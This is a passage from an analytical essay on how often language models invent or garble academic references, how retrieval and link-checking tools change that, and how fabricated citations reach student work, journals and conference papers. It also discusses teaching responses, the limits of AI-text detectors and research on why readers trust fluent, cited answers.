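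Naser's study is among the largest, with 69,557 references from ten models. He used the models' programming interfaces rather than chatbots with web search. He reports "hallucination" rates from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates overstate the problem, because his program counted any reference without a close match in a database as hallucinated, and 58 per cent of the failures were near matches that were probably real works. If they count as real, Haiku's rate falls to 22.8 per cent and the rate for all ten models together falls from about 42 to 17 per cent, which is still one reference in six. Newer models were not always better. On the strict count, the rate for OpenAI's small model fell from 45.3 to 11.4 per cent between generations, while the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8 to 56.8 per cent.

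Naser also found a simple way to spot fabricated references. He put each question to a model three times. Of the references that appeared only once, 29 per cent matched a real work, compared with 89 per cent of those that appeared at least twice. A model tends to repeat references it has learned but to invent different ones each time.

In physics and astronomy, invented references were already uncommon by mid-2025. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references from ChatGPT and Gemini. Only 3 per cent were to works that did not exist, but 64 per cent had at least one wrong detail, and the remaining third were entirely correct. The August 2026 study of medical questions that separated the kinds of error found the lowest rates. Details were wrong in 5.9 per cent of Claude's 2,956 references, 1.5 per cent of ChatGPT's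 3,792 and 0.2 per cent of Gemini's 928. Only 23 references led to no real publication, and all were from Claude, making up less than 1 per cent of its total.

These figures should not be read as a single downward trend, because the fields, prompts and matching rules all differ. *GhostCite* (2026) still found invalid citations at rates from 14 per cent for DeepSeek to 95 per cent for the Chinese model Hunyuan. But on well-covered subjects, it is now unusual for the leading chatbots to invent a work, which was once the normal result. None of these rates counts real works cited for claims they do not support, so a model could score perfectly and still cite the Dunns as refuting their own theory.

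### What retrieval changes

Much of the hope for better references comes from retrieval, which lets a model search the web or a database and write from what it finds. The model writes a query, a search engine returns titles, web addresses and passages, and the program adds these to the text that the model is continuing. Once that text includes a real title, copying it becomes the most likely continuation, and the model no longer needs to have learned the rare fact in training.

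Retrieval does not force a model to use the search results. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten systems cited with search switched on. They counted an address as invented if it was dead and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of it. The test is reasonable but imperfect, because the archive misses some real pages. Between 3 and 13 per cent of addresses failed. For four OpenAI models, none of the dead addresses had an archived copy, which suggests that the models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results.

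More searching did not guarantee better references. Google's "deep research" agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the worst rate at 13.3 per cent, while OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5 per cent. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent kept more closely to pages it had opened, but they could not inspect how either system worked. In the physics study, OpenAI's agent also did better than plain chat. *GhostCite*, by contrast, found that online search had no consistent effect.

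Models with search tools can still invent references when they find too few real ones. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested such tools in cardiology and found no invented references in lists of up to ten articles. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh item. Nine of these were on a new topic for which it had to find 22 articles. It seems to have run out of real papers and kept adding to the list. Kalai and colleagues had warned that models might do this, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

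Checking links afterwards works well for the narrow question of whether an address exists. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line Python tool that a model can call to test its own links. On 435 questions, it cut the share of dead links from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, for up to 14 rounds.

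AI citation checkers also make mistakes. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI systems that look for invented legal cases by searching CourtListener, a free database. The search did not find the cases behind about a tenth of the real citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66 per cent of those citations as invented, GPT-5 flagged 25 per cent, and a Claude agent flagged 11 per cent. Failing to find a work in one place is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, as Sharples's own search showed when he probably looked in the wrong journal.

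### How the forecast fared

Sharples was soon proved wrong about OpenAI. By October 2023, he listed web browsing among the features that came with ChatGPT in *Generative AI for Teaching, Learning and Assessment*. OpenAI has since published research on hallucination and released models that decline to answer far more often. Sharples was right that others would supply tools to check references and add genuine ones, but these tools do not reach everyone who needs them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented citations.

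His claim about the fundamental limitation has only partly held up. As he predicted, search and link checkers have not given language models an inspectable model of the world. But invented references have become much rarer, which is hard to explain if the missing world model was the main cause. His point about judging "accuracy and scholarship" applies better to misattribution. To notice that a source does not support a sentence, a system has to understand both, and looking up a title does not help with that.

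Whether Sharples was right about neuro-symbolic systems depends on how broadly we define the term. In another version of the 2023 slides, he contrasts symbolic AI, whose internal representations people can inspect, with neural networks, which are flexible but opaque. A language model that consults a library catalogue combines the two, since people can inspect the catalogue. But the catalogue holds records of publications, not knowledge of how the world works, and the neural network still has to interpret them. This is a much looser combination than the hybrid Sharples described to Crawford, and building it required no step-change.

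## What students, researchers and readers can trust

Sharples told Furze in 2022 that people had to take a language model's output "with a very critical eye". He feared that students would hand in generated work without reading it properly, that journals would receive generated papers, and that readers would assume a plausible text was accurate. His advice gets harder to follow as the models improve, because people who rarely find errors have less reason to check for them.

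### Students as critics

Sharples and Pérez y Pérez warned that students might leave the writing to the AI and hand in "plausible nonsense" without examining it. Sharples did not want universities to respond with a ban. In the August 2022 article, he says that when students adopt a device such as the pocket calculator or the mobile phone, teachers usually ignore it, then resist it, and accommodate it late. He hoped they would accommodate AI sooner.

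Sharples suggested that a teacher generate several essays on one topic and have students criticise them and write better ones. In a variant he credits to a Twitter discussion, each student generates answers to a complex question, judges them against the marking criteria and then writes an essay that draws on them. In 2023 he added a group version, in which students submit the same prompt several times and compare the replies before each writes an essay. For assessment, he proposed that each student do an independent research project, write a report, receive feedback and then write a critical reflection on both. He and Pérez y Pérez also recommended peer assessment and "teachback", in which a learner explains a topic back to someone else.

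Sharples thought that AI could not generate reflective assignments of this kind. But a student can now get one by pasting the report and the tutor's comments into a chatbot and asking for a reflection. The project is still a good assignment if the tutor knows it well enough to ask the student about it.

Searches found no trial of the critique exercise and no figures on how often students look up the references a chatbot gives them. The nearest evidence comes from *The New Calculator?* (2025), for which Simkute, Kewenig and colleagues interviewed 26 students and 11 educators at two British universities, starting in December 2023. The students had their own strategies for deciding when to rely on AI. They based these largely on unspoken rules, because the official guidelines were unclear, the universities were fixated on plagiarism and teachers gave inconsistent advice. The interviewees were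 volunteers describing their own habits, so the students among them may be more careful than most students, or may sound more careful than they are. Some students evidently still don't check references. According to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), Sarah Richardson is one of many professors who have found invented citations in student work.

Sharples's own university, the Open University, used his 2024 list of what to teach about AI to structure *A framework for the Learning and Teaching of Critical AI Literacy skills* (2025), and he was the framework's adviser. It calls for students to critique generated material, compare it with other sources and run the same prompt several times. The repeated prompts are meant to expose cultural bias, but they would also help students spot invented references, which Naser found tend to change from one run to the next.

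### The case for keeping AI out of most teaching

The philosophers Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *Bullshit universities*, also start from the nature of AI output, but they would keep it out of most university teaching. They accept the "bullshit" account of ChatGPT and also argue that its output is meaningless. On their view, telling someone something is an act for which the speaker can be held responsible, and a machine can't tell us anything because it can't be responsible. They borrow an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which a child announces that the house is on fire and starts playing with a teddy bear. The child doesn't understand "fire", because meaning the word commits a speaker to acting in certain ways. Sparrow and Flenady hold that machines can't act because they aren't moral agents, and conclude that the sentences machines produce have no content.

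That last step is weak because Brandom's example requires behaviour that fits the words, which is a lesser demand than moral responsibility. A dog isn't a moral agent, but it will run from a fire. Sparrow and Flenady also accept that reliable output can be evidence for a belief, much as wet umbrellas are evidence of rain. Such evidence is enough for a student who intends to look up every reference on a list.

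Sparrow and Flenady's argument about education is better, and it doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. They think it naive to expect teachers or students to keep checking AI output, because people who use a computer that works most of the time come to trust it all the time, a tendency known as automation bias. Checking also takes knowledge, and students who rely on AI throughout a degree acquire less of it. Writing is often how people discover what they think, so a student who has only learned to prompt may be unable to tell whether the result expresses her own view. Sparrow and Flenady would teach the use of AI in separate study-skills units, as universities teach the library catalogue. In other courses, they want smaller classes, more assessment by conversation and more supervised work.

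Sharples's exercise partly answers them. A student who earns marks for finding faults has a reason to stay alert and still has to write her own version. The exercise also belongs in subject classes. A study-skills unit can teach students to look up a title, but they need to know something about learning styles to find it odd that the Dunns would refute their own theory.

Criticising generated text is a useful exercise only if students know enough to find the faults and the text has faults worth finding. GPT-3's writing had plenty in 2022, but a class would find much less wrong with the essay Sharples showed a year later, whose eight references were all real. Students can also ask a second chatbot to criticise the first one's essay. It therefore seems best for students to learn to write and to read sources first, and then to criticise generated work in their own subject, aloud and in class.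 Sharples and Pérez y Pérez regarded supervised and oral exams as a costly, knee-jerk response, while Sparrow and Flenady think universities should pay for them. Sharples's projects would not be cheap either, because they need a teacher with time for each student.

### Why detectors fail and reference checks can work

Universities could avoid some of these choices if software reliably identified generated essays. Sharples thought it was futile to hope for such software. Plagiarism programs look for copied text, and a language model does not copy its essays. A better detector would need to examine structure, meaning and coherence, and he told Crawford that any AI that could detect these could also generate them. The result would be an arms race. A student could also evade a detector with light editing.

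GPT-3 mistook Sharples's own published prose for machine writing. The passage came from a 2010 paper, written a decade before GPT-3 existed, but GPT-3's reply mentioned "a somewhat stilted, awkward style". Sharples tried no more comparisons. A student whose honest essay was misclassified in the same way would have no publication date to prove that a person wrote it. But GPT-3 was not built as a detector, so its mistake is weak evidence about programs that are. Sharples's case against detectors depends on an arms race between them and text generators. His argument is plausible because developers can train a generator to evade a known detector, but he does not prove that detectors must always lose.

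Sharples made an exception for "checking citations and references". He didn't explain why, though a generator can change the style that a detector examines but not the published record used to check references. A student can pass a thorough check only by citing real works, which is what the teacher wants. An invented reference doesn't prove that a machine wrote the essay, but the student still has to explain it.

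### Invented references in print

Sharples also expected journals to need such checks. He called the paper he generated with GPT-3 a "harbinger of a flood of papers generated with the aid of AI". In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit of about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The proportion of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Topaz described the method in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, a Chinese newspaper interview by 林 (2026). His team checked more than 125 million references in several stages, including a first screening by a language model and a review by independent human checkers, and reached an accuracy of 91 per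 cent.

Yin's team used a different method and reached a far higher estimate for 2025. It searched for each reference's title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Such searches always miss some real works, so the team treated the failure rate before ChatGPT as ordinary error and counted only the excess above it. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27 per cent of references in PubMed Central, the archive Topaz used. It was 0.39 per cent on arXiv, a server for preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, a similar server for the social sciences.

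The two results for PubMed Central are hard to reconcile. At about 51 references per paper, Yin's 0.27 per cent is nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz found 57 per 10,000 even in early 2026, about one twenty-fourth as many. His team had to identify each fabrication individually and will have missed some. Yin's method would count a real work as invented if an AI tool had garbled its title badly enough, and it assumes that the rate of ordinary errors stayed constant. The true number probably lies between the two. Both teams found a steep rise beginning in mid-2024.

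Conference papers have the same problem, including those by people who study language models. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one invented reference, and half of those came from one conference, EMNLP 2025. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 such references, 66 of them complete fabrications, in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference.

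Checking references by hand gives lower numbers. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, a first search found 464 suspicious references, but the researchers could confirm only 30, in 14 papers. Confirmed cases in the proceedings of the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Even these include at least one real title with an entirely false list of authors, which is not strictly a fabricated reference.

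Yin's team found that invented references are thinly spread. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were untraceable rose by only 0.1. This suggests that many authors are accepting a few bad suggestions in papers that are otherwise their own, rather than generating a paper as Sharples did. The false references also tend to credit established researchers. When they named real people, those people had published 69 per cent more than those named in comparable genuine references. The false reference in which GPT-3 credited the Dunns fits this pattern.

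Topaz started the audit after a chatbot added a false reference to a commentary he had asked it to polish. He knew that such tools invent references and had checked every citation, but he missed the false one, and a journal editor queried it. An author who uses AI for editing should therefore check the references again after the last change.

### What journals do about them

Retractions show other ways invented references get into print. The Chinese writers 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, describe a commentary on the ageing brain that the American journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. Its authors had given Microsoft Copilot the identification numbers of articles in PubMed, a medical database, and asked it to turn them into formatted references. They did not check the result, and most of the dozen or so references could not be traced. The authors had apparently started with real sources and lost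 them in the formatting. In May the *Journal of Medical Ethics* had retracted a paper by an American high-school student who had used AI to find and understand sources. The journal also found evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review.

*The Lancet*'s journals hold authors responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, including the references. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor, explained the policy to 林 (2026) in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*. Software screens submissions for references it cannot find in databases, and editors investigate doubtful ones. If they find inappropriate invented citations, they reject the paper, even if acceptance is under way, and they may contact the authors' institution if the problem is common there. Kleinert conceded that current tools cannot always identify a convincing fake, and called on publishers to agree on what to do when they find one. The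 *Science* journals also use automated checks, and a spokesperson said the journals had found no invented references in their published papers.

Ordinary review catches few invented references. Yin's team estimated that 79 per cent of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically audit reference lists. The team also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals and found that 85 per cent of the invented references were still there after publication. When Topaz's team did its audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4 per cent of the affected papers. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly*, though not obliged to, wrote to Richardson, the professor who had seen invented citations in her students' work, to tell her about one that used her name.

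These figures lag behind the technology. Biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so papers from early 2026 mostly reflect the chatbots of 2025. In November 2026 a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". That may prove true of new papers, but earlier papers with hallucinated references are still in the archives.

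### Why readers believe what they read

Sharples feared that readers would accept generated text "in an unthinking way". In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge such text. They recruited 301 Americans and showed each 40 questions with a language model's answers. In the first experiment, every answer came with the model's usual explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, and the researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the model had assigned.

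One measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models' probabilities scored 75 to 78 per cent, but readers' confidence scored only 59 to 60. So the probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations did not convey it to readers.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording from "I am sure" to "I am not sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Confident wording strongly raised people's trust. Longer explanations also raised trust but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which is good evidence that false fluency persuades readers.

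People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This finding may not carry over to everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Someone used to better answers would naturally guess too high. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for participants' failure to tell good answers from bad, although most of them had no expertise in the subjects.

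When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, readers were better at judging how likely the model's answers were to be correct, but they did not answer the questions more accurately themselves. Readers who learn that an answer is doubtful still have to find the right one elsewhere.

Citations are supposed to tell readers where to look. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links to relevant web pages, and others got links taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, and one citation raised trust as much as five. The citations had not improved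 the answers, because the researchers searched for even the relevant links after ChatGPT had finished writing.

Ding and colleagues report that even random links raised trust overall, though less than relevant ones did. This suggests that readers cared at least somewhat about what a citation pointed to. When people checked the random links, the advantage disappeared. Those answers averaged 7.55 for trust, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

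Participants checked the citations for just under 10 per cent of the answers that had them (193 of 1,976). Checking meant holding the mouse over a number until the web address appeared, so the share who opened and read the page must have been lower. Those who checked also trusted the answers less, but the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they were already suspicious. Participants had little at stake, and a doctor or a lawyer might be more careful, though Topaz was careful and still missed a fabricated reference.

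### Verifiable evidence

In 2023 Sharples asked how people and AI systems could come to agree. He answered that the systems "must be able to provide verifiable evidence to justify opinions or decisions", and must reason in a way that people can follow. A link to a real article partly meets these requirements, but the evidence is useful only if somebody verifies it.

Even when a citation is real, the reader has to open the source and find the passage that supports the claim. Anyone who checked the 2023 essay that misreported Pashler and colleagues against their paper would have caught the error. The reader should also check what kind of work the source is, since a short commentary is weaker evidence than a meta-analysis.

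The source may itself be unsound. A journal may have retracted it, or it may rest on references that nobody has checked. Topaz found 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers, and doctors' guidelines draw on reviews.

Omissions are the hardest thing to check in a text. An essay on learning styles could cite only the Dunns and their supporters, get every detail right and report each study fairly, and still mislead a reader who had never heard of the critics. Reference-checking software would not flag it, and the reader would discover the omission only by searching for work the essay did not cite.
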